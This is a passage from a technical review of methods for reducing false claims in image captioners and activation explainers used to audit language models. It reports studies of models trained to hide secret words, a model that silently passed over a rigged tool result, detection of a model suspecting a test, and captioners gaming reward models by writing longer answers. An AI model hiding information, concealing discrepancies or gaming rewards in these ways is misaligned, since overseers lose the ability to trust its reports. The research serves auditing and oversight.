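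Bendre and colleagues' explanation is that the subtraction carries no information about which objects are real. They report that it raises the scores of invented objects more often than it lowers them. But adding the same amount to every word's score changes no probabilities, so the subtraction only helps if real objects gain more than invented ones. Invented objects gained more on average in all three models with VCD. Self-Introspective Decoding, which subtracts the scores the model gives when it keeps only the least important parts of the image, raised real objects more in all three. Some contrasts therefore seem to carry a useful signal, although Self-Introspective Decoding still did worse than greedy decoding.

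Neither critique tests a missing image or a different one. The best evidence for those choices is the improvement in CHAIR that Zhao and colleagues report over a sampling baseline. For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR fell from 54.6% to 43.8%, more than the 7-point drop that Bendre and colleagues got by switching from sampling to greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5-VL, it fell by under 2 points, much less than the 8 points from that switch. A comparison with greedy decoding on the same images would settle whether a different image is worth using.

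### Amplifying attention to the image

A more direct way to give the image greater weight is to change the model's attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head scores the earlier tokens to decide how much information to take from each one. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *ASCD*, first measure which heads favor text over image tokens most strongly in 500 reference pictures. They then run the model twice for each word:

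- In the run they want to favor, they raise the attention scores for the image in those text-heavy heads.
- In the run they subtract, they lower the scores of the few image tokens that attract the most attention.

The change to a score A in the favored run is

A′ = A + k · |A|

With k at 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 3, which multiplies that token's weight by about 2.7 relative to the weight of a token whose score stays the same. The absolute value makes negative scores rise too.

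Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for both ASCD and the baseline, so the cutoff can't explain their results. With ASCD, CHAIRs fell from 53.2% to 35.6% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 31.2% to 24.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. When they ran VCD on LLaVA-1.5 under the same conditions, CHAIRs rose to 56.8%. ASCD also left accuracy on GQA's general questions about images unchanged at 61.3%, while VCD lowered it to 59.4%.

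The ASCD result is the strongest evidence here against the claim that contrastive decoding can't reduce hallucination. But ASCD both changes the attention and subtracts a second run, and the main results don't show how much each contributes. They also leave out caption length and coverage, so shorter or less detailed captions could explain some of the drop in hallucination. On POPE, where length doesn't matter, LLaVA-1.5 gained about one point, and a constant push toward "yes" can gain at least as much.

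### Stronger injection of the activation

The closest equivalent that researchers have tested on activation explainers is to inject the activation more strongly. Activation Oracles normally rescale the activation v to the length of the placeholder's vector h before adding it. Bauer and colleagues tried larger multiples s of that length:

h′ = h + s · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If v and h are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the combined vector and the activation is s / √(1 + s²), which is 0.71 at normal strength and 0.89 at double strength. The final recipe uses double strength, so the activation dominates whatever the placeholder token contributed.

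Stronger injection raised AObench's hallucination score from 79% to 85% (higher is better), although the overall AObench score rose only slightly. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models are biased toward treating all tokens as about equally important. In ordinary text, an answer rarely depends on one token, but an oracle's answer may depend on a handful of placeholders. A longer vector may help overcome this bias.

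Stronger injection and amplified attention have the same purpose, but they are applied at different stages. ASCD changes an already trained captioner while it is running. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles with the stronger injection, so the oracles could learn to use it. Their result doesn't show that increasing the injection strength after training would help. Doing so might just give the oracle vectors unlike any it has received before.

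Bauer and colleagues cite Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that NLAs are also quite sensitive to the strength, which is set by the fixed constant. An NLA's activation completely replaces the placeholder's embedding, so it has no h to outweigh. A plausible reason for the sensitivity is that each layer of a typical language model reads a rescaled copy of a vector but adds its update to the original. With a small constant, the early layers' updates could quickly outweigh the activation, and with a large one they would hardly change it.

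In informal comparisons on Qwen3-8B, oracles that used the NLA injection method did considerably worse than those that used addition. Bauer and colleagues' explanation is that an activation fits in better after the second layer than at the input, because vectors at the input differ much more from later ones than vectors in neighboring layers differ from each other. If that is right, the injection's location may matter as much as its strength.

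### Testing contrastive decoding on explainers

In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues apply a version of contrastive decoding to Patchscopes explainers. They contrast the word scores from a prompt that contains the activation with those from the same prompt without it, and report more faithful answers. Whether this would also help Activation Oracles and NLAs appears to be an open question.

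An experiment would need something to subtract, and each option has a weakness:

| Input for the subtracted run | What the subtraction penalizes | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Words that follow from the prompt and earlier words | The explainer never had this input in training |
| The average activation | The same, plus content common to most activations | The average may not resemble any real activation |
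| An activation from an unrelated text | Words the explainer favors for most inputs | One unrelated text may be unrepresentative |
| An activation from a similar text | The same, plus the shared topic | Correct themes lose probability along with wrong names |

An unrelated activation is probably the best starting point because it is the closest equivalent to a different photograph. Averaging several such activations would reduce the influence of any one text.

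The captioning results show which controls to include. The experiment should compare contrastive decoding against plain greedy decoding, the cutoff alone, and random numbers in place of the subtraction. For yes-or-no questions, it should also include a constant shift as a control or report AUC, which a constant shift can't improve.

Contrastive decoding would have to reduce false claims without lowering the number of claims or the hard-negative separation below their levels under greedy decoding, because vaguer claims also lower assertion risk. Models with a known secret word would be a useful additional test because the right answer is not in the source text. Subtracting the scores produced with an unrelated activation should make habitual wrong answers, such as the NLA's frequent "book", less common.

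Subtracting the prior is more likely to remove true statements when the prior and the activation agree. An explainer copied from the target model may predict "Korea" after a Korean name even without the activation, so the subtraction could remove "Korea" when it is correct, much as M3ID can leave out the man holding the leash. The experiment should therefore count both the correct and the false claims that the subtraction removes.

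## Repeated sampling, confidence scores and declining to answer

Contrastive decoding changes what an explainer writes. A simpler check is to ask the explainer the same question several times, with some randomness in word choice, and see whether the answers agree. A detail that the explainer reads from the activation should appear in most answers, while a guess should vary between them.

Suppose an auditor asks an oracle to name a Korean king, draws ten answers, and accepts a name only if it appears at least eight times. If the activation makes "Jungjong" 90% likely in each sample, that name passes 93% of the time. A guessed name that is only 30% likely passes less than 0.2% of the time. But a strong prior can also make a wrong name 90% likely. If the oracle answers "Sejong" for nearly every text about Joseon, that name will usually pass even when the text is about another king.

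In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found a default of this kind. They gave a Qwen3 model arithmetic problems and used an oracle to predict the number the model was about to produce. The oracle output 10 for problems whose answers were −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138. They didn't sample each problem repeatedly, but since the oracle gave the same number for such different problems, it would probably also repeat that number across samples of any one problem. Swapping in activations from another problem exposes the default, but taking more samples from the same activations would not.

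### Uncertain words in captions

A captioner provides a cheap measure of doubt even without repeated samples, namely the probability it gave each word. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, turned this into a score:

uncertainty = −log p(object | image, earlier words)

An object with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30. Invented objects mostly had high scores, while real objects more often had low ones.

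Their remedy, LURE, is a second vision-language model that revises captions. A program first replaces the uncertain objects, and any objects near the end of the caption, with the tag "[IDK]" (for "I don't know"). The reviser then checks the image and either fills in an object or drops the mention. The final caption contains no tags, so the reader can't tell which objects were in doubt.

A low word probability doesn't always mean the captioner is uncertain about the image. It may be splitting its probability between synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch". Invented objects are also more common late in a caption, and *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that this can mislead detectors that rely on attention to the image. Some apparent links between attention and hallucination reversed or disappeared depending on whether the analysis separated objects by position and repetition.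 Word probabilities could have a similar problem, so a fair test would compare real and invented objects at the same point in the caption.

Researchers have also used agreement as a training signal. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) applies preference optimization based on a model's consistency with itself. It reports that LLaVA-1.5 trained this way had a response-level hallucination rate of 4.74% on the captioning test Object HalBench, the lowest in its comparison. Such training has no obvious way to correct mistakes that a model makes consistently.

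### What a consensus filter discards

Bauer and colleagues tried repeated sampling on the secret-word task. A single answer from their oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They drew ten answers per item and kept only the items where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the remaining answers were right.

For every 1,000 items, the oracle gets about 466 right without the filter. With it, the auditor keeps 194 answers, 183 right and 11 wrong. The filter removes nearly all of the 534 wrong answers, but also about 283 right ones. Roughly a third of the discarded answers were right, so disagreement doesn't prove that the oracle found nothing. A lower threshold keeps more right answers but also more wrong ones.

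Secret words suit this method because each answer is a single word. With longer answers, somebody has to decide whether two sentences with different wording make the same claim. Vague answers also match each other more easily than specific ones. In Jakkli and colleagues' work, a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's responses to be generic. A common response was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any math problem. A consensus filter could keep ten copies of that response and discard a correct explanation of the mistake because it appeared less consistently.

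### Claims that recur across token positions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for agreement between explanations of different activations. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last 10 tokens of each text and counted how often each claim from the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. In practice, they give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several positions.

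Neighboring activations, however, do not provide independent evidence, because they are computed from almost the same preceding text and the same verbalizer explains them all with the same prior. If the topic leads the verbalizer to name a particular royal chronicle at one position, it will probably name the same chronicle at the next.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that true claims reappear at a given position 60% of the time and false ones 20%. One reappearance triples the odds that the claim is true, which raises its probability from 50% to 75%. Three independent reappearances would raise it to 96%. If the three positions always agree, they count as one, and the probability stays at 75%.

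A better approach is to compare how often a claim recurs with a baseline rate. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's released NLAs to models that had each been trained to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). On identical text that contained none of these words, the explanations named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. A majority vote would have rejected the right word, which was missing from at least three-quarters of positions, and it stood out only because the wrong words were much rarer.

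Some information is also local. Bazzani and Mossing found that a secret word appeared in explanations far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere. When the target model had made up a fact because a tool was broken, the fabrication was about equally likely to appear in explanations from any position within the made-up text. Recurrence is a reasonable test for information that is spread out in this way, but it can miss local information.

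A claim that appears only once can be useful because of where it appears. In one audit, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point, rather than planned to deceive. A filter that kept only recurring claims would have removed the reference to deception.

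The opposite rule can produce false alarms. To measure whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, the same researchers flagged a transcript if any of 50 explanations mentioned such a suspicion. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts. In practice, it flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that flagging 20% of transcripts doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

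### Five ways to score an oracle's confidence

Auditors need to know how far they can trust an oracle's individual answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure this on the secret-word task:

- **Word probability:** the probability the oracle gave to its answer.
- **Agreement:** the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word.
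- **Written number:** the oracle's reply when asked how confident it is from 0 to 100.
- **Label scoring:** the probability the oracle gives to "very high" when it has to choose among five confidence labels.
- **Forced choice:** the probability of each of the 20 possible secret words, rescaled so that they add up to 1.

They tested oracles for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. They collected 6,000 samples per method and oracle by combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle. The words never appeared in the target model's text, so an oracle without the activations could have been right at most one time in 20.

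A confidence score is calibrated if answers with a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. The calibration error sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) · |accuracy − average confidence|

AUC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four oracles.

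| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 22–43% | 3.7–25.5 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement, temperature 1 | 22–43% | 5.7–17.7 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 56.2–78.3 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 6.9–42.5 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 7.8–13.1 | 0.92–0.96 |

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. An oracle that is right 22% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 22% confidence for every answer, but those scores would not help anyone pick out the right answers. The table therefore also includes AUC.

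The confidence scores that the oracles write are nearly useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of answers about a model hiding "blue", the Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence in both the right answer and the wrong one. Agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Label scoring is somewhat more informative, because although "very high" is almost always the most likely label, its probability tends to be higher when the answer is right.

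Forced choice works best because it removes competition from irrelevant words. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.60 and "password" 0.20, neither of which is a candidate word, while the candidate "moon" gets 0.15 and all the other candidates together get 0.05. In free text, its likeliest answer is "secret". Forced choice counts only the candidates, so "moon" gets 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. In the real results, between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers included none of the 20 candidate words, and forced choice found the right word in 32% to 48% of those cases.

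Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the list, which rules out every word except 20. But chance would give only 5%, so the oracles clearly had information that their written answers didn't show. The larger problem for an auditor is that forced choice always produces an answer, even when the real secret is not on the list. The rescaled probabilities still add up to 1, so a wrong candidate can look likely.

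A short list of options can leave out the right answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It compares the scores of the two words and averages over both orders, since an oracle may give a higher score to the last option. Averaging handles the order effect, but the list has no option for a model that has formed no belief about which setting it is in.

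### Auditing without a list of answers

An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal usually has no list of candidates and no solved examples. Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement across samples drawn at temperature 1 here. The auditor can then rank the answers by agreement and check the top ones by hand. Ten samples give most of the benefit of 20.

Temperature controls how much the samples vary, so agreement between them means little unless the temperature is set well. For Gemma-2-9B, the calibration error was 61 points at a temperature of 0.3, where the samples mostly repeat the most likely answer whether it is right or wrong. The error fell to 18 points at 1.0 and to 4 points at 1.75. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature for the other words.

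An auditor could train a few models with known secrets for this purpose, but the setting may not carry over to a different kind of secret. Accuracy varied widely even among common words. With agreement at temperature 1, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83% of the time for "moon" and 12% for "rock". When Torrielli and colleagues used labeled answers to rescale that oracle's word probabilities, the calibration error was 1.8 points on other answers about the same words and 12.8 points on new words. A hidden goal differs from these words more than they differ from each other, so an auditor should use the scores to decide what to check first, not as probabilities.

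### Saying "I can't tell"

An explainer with a usable confidence score could decline to answer when the score is low. Where to set the cutoff depends on the cost of a mistake. *I-CALM* (2026), a method for language models that answer ordinary questions, announces that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining earns 0.4. If the chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only if

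2p − 1 > 0.4, or p > 0.7

The table applies these payoffs to 1,000 items from the consensus experiment.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points | Points if only right answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 466 | 534 | 0 | −68 | 466 |
| Answer only with consensus | 183 | 11 | 806 | 494 | 183 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |

If only right answers count, a model does better by guessing than by declining. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of declining in vision-language models, likewise notes that standard training often rewards producing an answer. The original recipe for training oracles always requires an answer, so it does little to teach them to decline.

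Giving the oracle the option to decline in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. Jakkli and colleagues asked it questions such as whether the target model was uncertain about something, and told it to say "not sure" if the answer was no. The oracle often gave a generic answer anyway. This was not a clean test of declining, though, because "not sure" meant that the target model had no doubts, not that the oracle couldn't tell.

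Another of their experiments shows more clearly why declining would help. They gave the target model either a complete logic puzzle or one with a key fact missing, and took activations from identical words in both cases. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. It reported missing information for 59% of the complete puzzles. It apparently couldn't distinguish the two cases, but it answered anyway.

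*Abstain-R1* and *TruthRL*, two 2026 projects cited in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), train ordinary language models to decline to answer, using rewards that a program can check. No one seems to have published an activation explainer trained this way. Jakkli and colleagues recommend such training, and Torrielli and colleagues consider it complementary to their own methods.

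The main difficulty would be finding examples where "I can't tell" is the right answer. Blank vectors are easy to produce, but vision-language models that learned to decline blank images still sometimes described the wrong patient's scan instead of declining. An explainer would need real activations that lack the requested information. One option is to ask the explainer about details the target model never received. Training would also need matching examples where the answer is present, or the explainer could do well by always declining.

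Evaluators then have to separate declining from hedging. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on physics videos, counts "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer because the model still commits to a direction. It counts evasive replies as declining. Counting an oracle's evasive replies that way would be too generous, because an auditor who reads "I can't tell" knows to try another method but could mistake a vague reply like "the model is reconsidering its approach" for a finding. Pressing an oracle for detail may not help, since *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, reports that oracles confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific.

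An NLA isn't asked a question that it could decline to answer, but it could mark individual claims as doubtful. "A king of Joseon, possibly Sejong" would give the reconstructor the same clue as "King Sejong of Joseon" and would also show the reader that the name is a guess. Zhai and colleagues similarly trained LLaVA to put brackets around objects it might be guessing. It is not known whether a verbalizer could learn to mark its guesses as reliably.

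## Training explainers to avoid false claims

The usual training of oracles and NLAs does little to discourage guessing. Early vision-language models had the same problem. To fix it, captioning researchers have mostly tried adding training questions about things that are not in the picture, or training the model to prefer the better of two answers.

### Questions about absent objects

In early 2023, most vision-language models learned only from questions about things that were in the picture, so they had little reason ever to answer "no". Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4 write 400,000 instructions and answers from human descriptions of pictures. Some of the instructions in this dataset, LRV-Instruction, are deliberately misleading:

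- They mention something absent, such as a hot air balloon.
- They describe a real object wrongly, such as giving a woman's clothes the wrong color.
- They change a fact, such as a name or date from a news caption.

In this data, the right answer points out the mistake. Training on it raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on questions with a negative answer from 55% to 78% on a general benchmark. The model mainly learned to reject unlikely objects. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 86% on POPE's random questions, but only from 60% to 65% on the adversarial questions, which ask about objects that would fit the scene.

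The model's accuracy depended on the mix of positive and negative training examples. When all the examples were positive, it got almost none of the negative questions right. With equal numbers of both, it got 92% of the positive questions and over 80% of the negative ones right. With only negative examples, it got 10% of the positive questions right.

The equivalent for an Activation Oracle would be to ask it for a patient's name when the source text gives none, and train it to answer that there is no name. The training data would need a careful balance between these questions and ones that do have an answer, since oracles based on Qwen already tend to answer "No" to everything.

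### Training on a better and a worse caption

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good answers but not its own mistakes. Preference optimization uses both. For an image v and a prompt x, it takes a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

L = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺ | v, x) / π₀(y⁺ | v, x) − log π(y⁻ | v, x) / π₀(y⁻ | v, x) ] )

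Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the loss depends on the two ratios. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41.

This formula doesn't include the reason y⁺ is better. If the accurate answers are also shorter or more formal, the model can lower its loss by writing that way.

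Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a training method called HA-DPO in *Beyond Hallucinations*. They had GPT-4 find and correct the errors in a model's descriptions of 2,000 pictures. The corrected descriptions were in GPT-4's style and the originals were not, and training on these pairs damaged the model until it repeated the same word or sentence. They solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both descriptions in each pair, keeping the errors in the uncorrected one.

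HA-DPO training raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the random POPE questions from 51% to 86%. The share of POPE questions it answered "yes" to fell from 98.7% to 42.2%. The model could evidently tell present objects from absent ones once it stopped answering "yes" to nearly every question. But the share of sentences with a hallucination in its free descriptions fell only from 47.3% to 44.4%.

For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had human annotators correct only the wrong parts of 1,400 responses, so each pair of original and corrected responses differs in almost nothing but accuracy. The corrected responses averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrections each. Training gave the corrected words five times the weight of the others, although ordinary DPO did nearly as well. People found hallucinations in 55.5% of responses with the extra weight and 57.5% with ordinary DPO, a difference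 of about three responses out of 146.

The base model, Muffin, invented an object in 50.5% of its detailed descriptions, and RLHF-V lowered this to 12.2%. In the human evaluation, which covered all kinds of hallucination, the rate fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning on an older set of human-written questions and answers, without preference pairs, had already lowered that rate to 65.1%. But that step didn't reduce invented objects, so the drop in those came from the preference pairs.

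Yu and colleagues also tested whether their model still invents objects that are typical of a scene, such as a person in a street. They took the ten most frequent objects in each of four kinds of scene and compared how often models invented them in that scene and in all pictures. The averages over the four scenes are:

| Model | All pictures | Typical scene | Difference | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
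| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 points | 42% |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 points | 43% |

The RLHF-V paper concludes from the smaller absolute difference that its model is more robust against overgeneralizing. But the relative increase is the same for both models, so although preference training made invented objects much rarer, the remaining ones seem to follow the language prior as closely as before.

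### Reward models that know the right answer

Correcting responses by hand is slow. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) instead paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human judgments of which of two responses was better. They trained a reward model to predict these judgments, then used its scores for reinforcement learning.

The reward model was itself a version of LLaVA, and it sometimes missed hallucinations. The captioner learned to get high scores by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues gave the reward model five human captions of each picture so it could check the answer against them. They also penalized long answers.

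| Training | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Reward model with captions, plus penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Higher is better in both columns. The ordinary reward model improved only general quality, while the full method improved both scores. However, the table doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. MMHal-Bench also has only 96 questions, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

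An example from Sun and colleagues shows how a detailed answer can please a judge without being well supported. A sign in a photograph reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", and the trained model identifies the place as George Bush Intercontinental Airport. That may be right, but Houston has a second large airport. Sun and colleagues present the answer as more helpful than the baseline's "an airport".

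Later work has found the same weakness in other rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the reward depended only on the final outcome, models exploited it in up to 48.1% of cases. Larger models exploited it less often, but size alone did not solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes ContextRL, a newer method that gives the reward model complete reference solutions, much as Sun and colleagues gave their reward model captions.

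### What happened to detail

Yu and colleagues tested the early methods side by side. The detail score is GPT-4's rating of each model's detailed descriptions.

| Model | Descriptions with an invented object | Responses with any hallucination (human raters) | Detail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 63.0% | 80.8% | 74.3 |
| Trained on LRV-Instruction | 32.3% | 82.9% | 47.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' model | 38.1% | 72.6% | 74.3 |
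| Muffin | 50.5% | 74.7% | 79.7 |
| RLHF-V (based on Muffin) | 12.2% | 55.5% | 75.3 |

Liu, Lin and colleagues limited the training answers in LRV-Instruction to 30 words to keep out irrelevant content. Descriptions from the model trained on it had by far the lowest detail score, yet human raters found hallucinations in more of its responses than in any other model's.

RLHF-V lost about four points on GPT-4's rating of detail, which is small next to the drop in invented objects. But that rating doesn't measure how many objects a description covers. In one published example, RLHF-V described a dog watching television in two sentences, while InstructBLIP used seven. Since longer captions contain more errors, some of RLHF-V's improvement may come from writing less.

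The newer methods reward coverage directly. *BalCapRL* (2026) splits a caption into single claims, as FeedQuill did in 2025, and gives one reward for the share of claims that are correct and another for how much of a reference caption they cover. *CCCaption* (2026) also pairs a reward for correctness with one for completeness. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) bases its reward on differences between captions that a model has checked against the image, and is meant to avoid "conservative under-captioning".

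*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what happens when one of the two rewards is missing. Precision and recall here count claims instead of objects:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Full method, with both | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

Training on any single reward sacrificed some of what that reward did not measure. More surprisingly, the full method had better precision than training on precision alone, so accuracy and coverage do not always trade off.

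*CapRL++* (2026) uses a less direct method, in which another model answers questions about the picture using only the caption. The captioner's reward depends mainly on how many answers are right. The caption "An indoor scene" would earn little, because the other model could answer few questions from it. The most detailed attempt to train an activation explainer with preference pairs uses nearly the same reward.

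### AVPO: recover the text first, then answer

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues introduce AVPO (Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization), which splits the work of an oracle between two models. The first, the inverter, receives one activation and writes out the source text as well as it can, without seeing the user's question. The second, an ordinary language model (Qwen3-32B), answers the question from that text alone. A user can read the text to see where an answer came from.

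The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens. The preference training then works as follows:

1. The inverter writes eight versions of the text for each activation.
2. A program scores each version.
3. The highest-scoring version becomes y⁺ and the lowest-scoring one y⁻. The program skips the activation if their scores are too close or if y⁺ matches the source text's names and numbers less well than y⁻.
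4. DPO trains the inverter on these pairs, and the process can start again with the improved inverter.

The score has three parts:

R = 0.35 · G + 0.35 · D + 0.30 · A

G is the grade for an answer about the gist of the text, and D is the grade for an answer about a detail. A is an F1 score for names and numbers. If the source text contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the inverter writes "Alice" and "London", one item matches. The source has three items and the output has two, so A is 2 · 1 / (3 + 2), or 0.4.

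The average grade for gist and detail rose from 0.389 to 0.472 after one round and 0.624 after four, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model and the smaller Qwen3-4B as the inverter. The best earlier explainer in the comparison, UAV, scored 0.492. In a separate test, fine-tuning on only the better versions hardly helped, so the contrast with the worse versions matters.

The same language model graded the answers in training and in the main test, which could favor AVPO. But the improvement also appeared when another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded answers on 250 harmful requests of a kind not in the training data. With Llama itself as the inverter, AVPO's score for identifying what the user wanted rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

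The training also had drawbacks. With Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs that consisted largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 36.6%, and average length grew from 29 to 48 words. The match with the source text's names and numbers did not improve. In the test that compared different rewards, it was 0.232 before preference training and 0.228 after one round. With Qwen3-4B as the inverter for Llama, it declined further over later rounds.

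### Why the reward still favors guessing

AVPO's reward does little to discourage false claims. The judge gives 0 both to an answer that names the wrong person and to a vague one. If the inverter's best guess is that a text is about King Sejong, with only a 30% chance of being right, naming him scores an average of 0.3 on a question about the king's name, while writing "a king" scores 0.

The names-and-numbers score does penalize wrong names, but not by much. Suppose c items match out of s in the source text and r in the output, so that A = 2c / (s + r). Adding a name that is right with probability p changes the expected score to 2(c + p) / (s + r + 1), which is higher whenever

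p > A / 2

At a score of 0.23, a name is worth adding if it is more than about 12% likely to be right. If nothing matches yet, any guess is worth adding. AVPO's preference training is therefore better described as training to recover more of the text than to avoid false claims.

### Invented patient names

AVPO's most striking result seems to contradict this. Zhao, He and colleagues tested AVPO on 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes about ten fictitious patients, asking each explainer for the patient's name, age, sex and main complaint. They had retrained the three earlier explainers on AVPO's training texts. The last row shows AVPO's second model answering without any text.

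| Explainer | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Complaint (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 0.46 |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 0.52 |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 0.50 |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 0.38 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 0.51 |
| Second model alone | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0.11 |

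The earlier explainers invented a name for nearly every patient, while AVPO did so for at most 10%. AVPO's rate was already 6% before preference training and rose slightly afterwards, so the two-stage design must account for most of the difference.

One summary is about Ms. Montgomery, aged 44, who has irregular periods and hot flashes. Before preference training, the inverter wrote that a 45-year-old female had come to the clinic with hot flashes and irregular menses. This text contains no name, so the second model answered that none was mentioned. UAV and the LatentQA explainer both answered "Ms. Smith". Their training questions always had an answer, so they never learned to say that a name was missing.

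This suggests training a question-answering explainer partly on unanswerable questions, as Liu, Lin and colleagues trained captioners. The experiment didn't include this simpler remedy, but it might also stop the explainer from inventing names. Testing it would show whether AVPO's second stage is necessary.

AVPO also recovered almost no names. After four rounds, it gave the right name for 3% of the summaries and a wrong one for 10%, so about a quarter of the names it gave were right, compared with about 9% for LatentQA. AVPO is more reliable mainly because it usually gives no name.

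AVPO also lost some correct information after preference training. It got the patient's sex right 70% of the time, no better than the second model did without any text, and its accuracy on age fell from 49% to 27%. Zhao, He and colleagues suggest that the reward rarely covered such details. Captioners trained only for precision lose coverage in a similar way, but AVPO's score for the main complaint improved.

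The experiment also counted no invented details other than names, so a low rate of invented names does not mean that the rest of the text is accurate. In another case, a 17-year-old called Mr. Smith had sharp chest pain. AVPO gave no name and put his age at 16, but it added a fever and a past tuberculosis vaccination that were not in the summary.

### A reward for accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct approach with NLAs, adding a reward for factual accuracy to the usual reward for reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the text up to the activation and four continuations that the target model might have written. It then gives each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and training adds

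0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

to the reconstruction reward. The number 0.0213 makes this term responsible for about half of the variation in the total reward.

Using this reward throughout training made false claims less common, but mainly because the explanations became vaguer. One source text announced an event with Cornell gift cards as the prize and recognition for students of Korean. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, in a "likely university setting".

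The vague version is better for that one detail, because "university setting" is true and naming two wrong universities could mislead a reader. But the same NLA described a list of music genres as a "music listing involving release or artist context", which gives the reader very little information.

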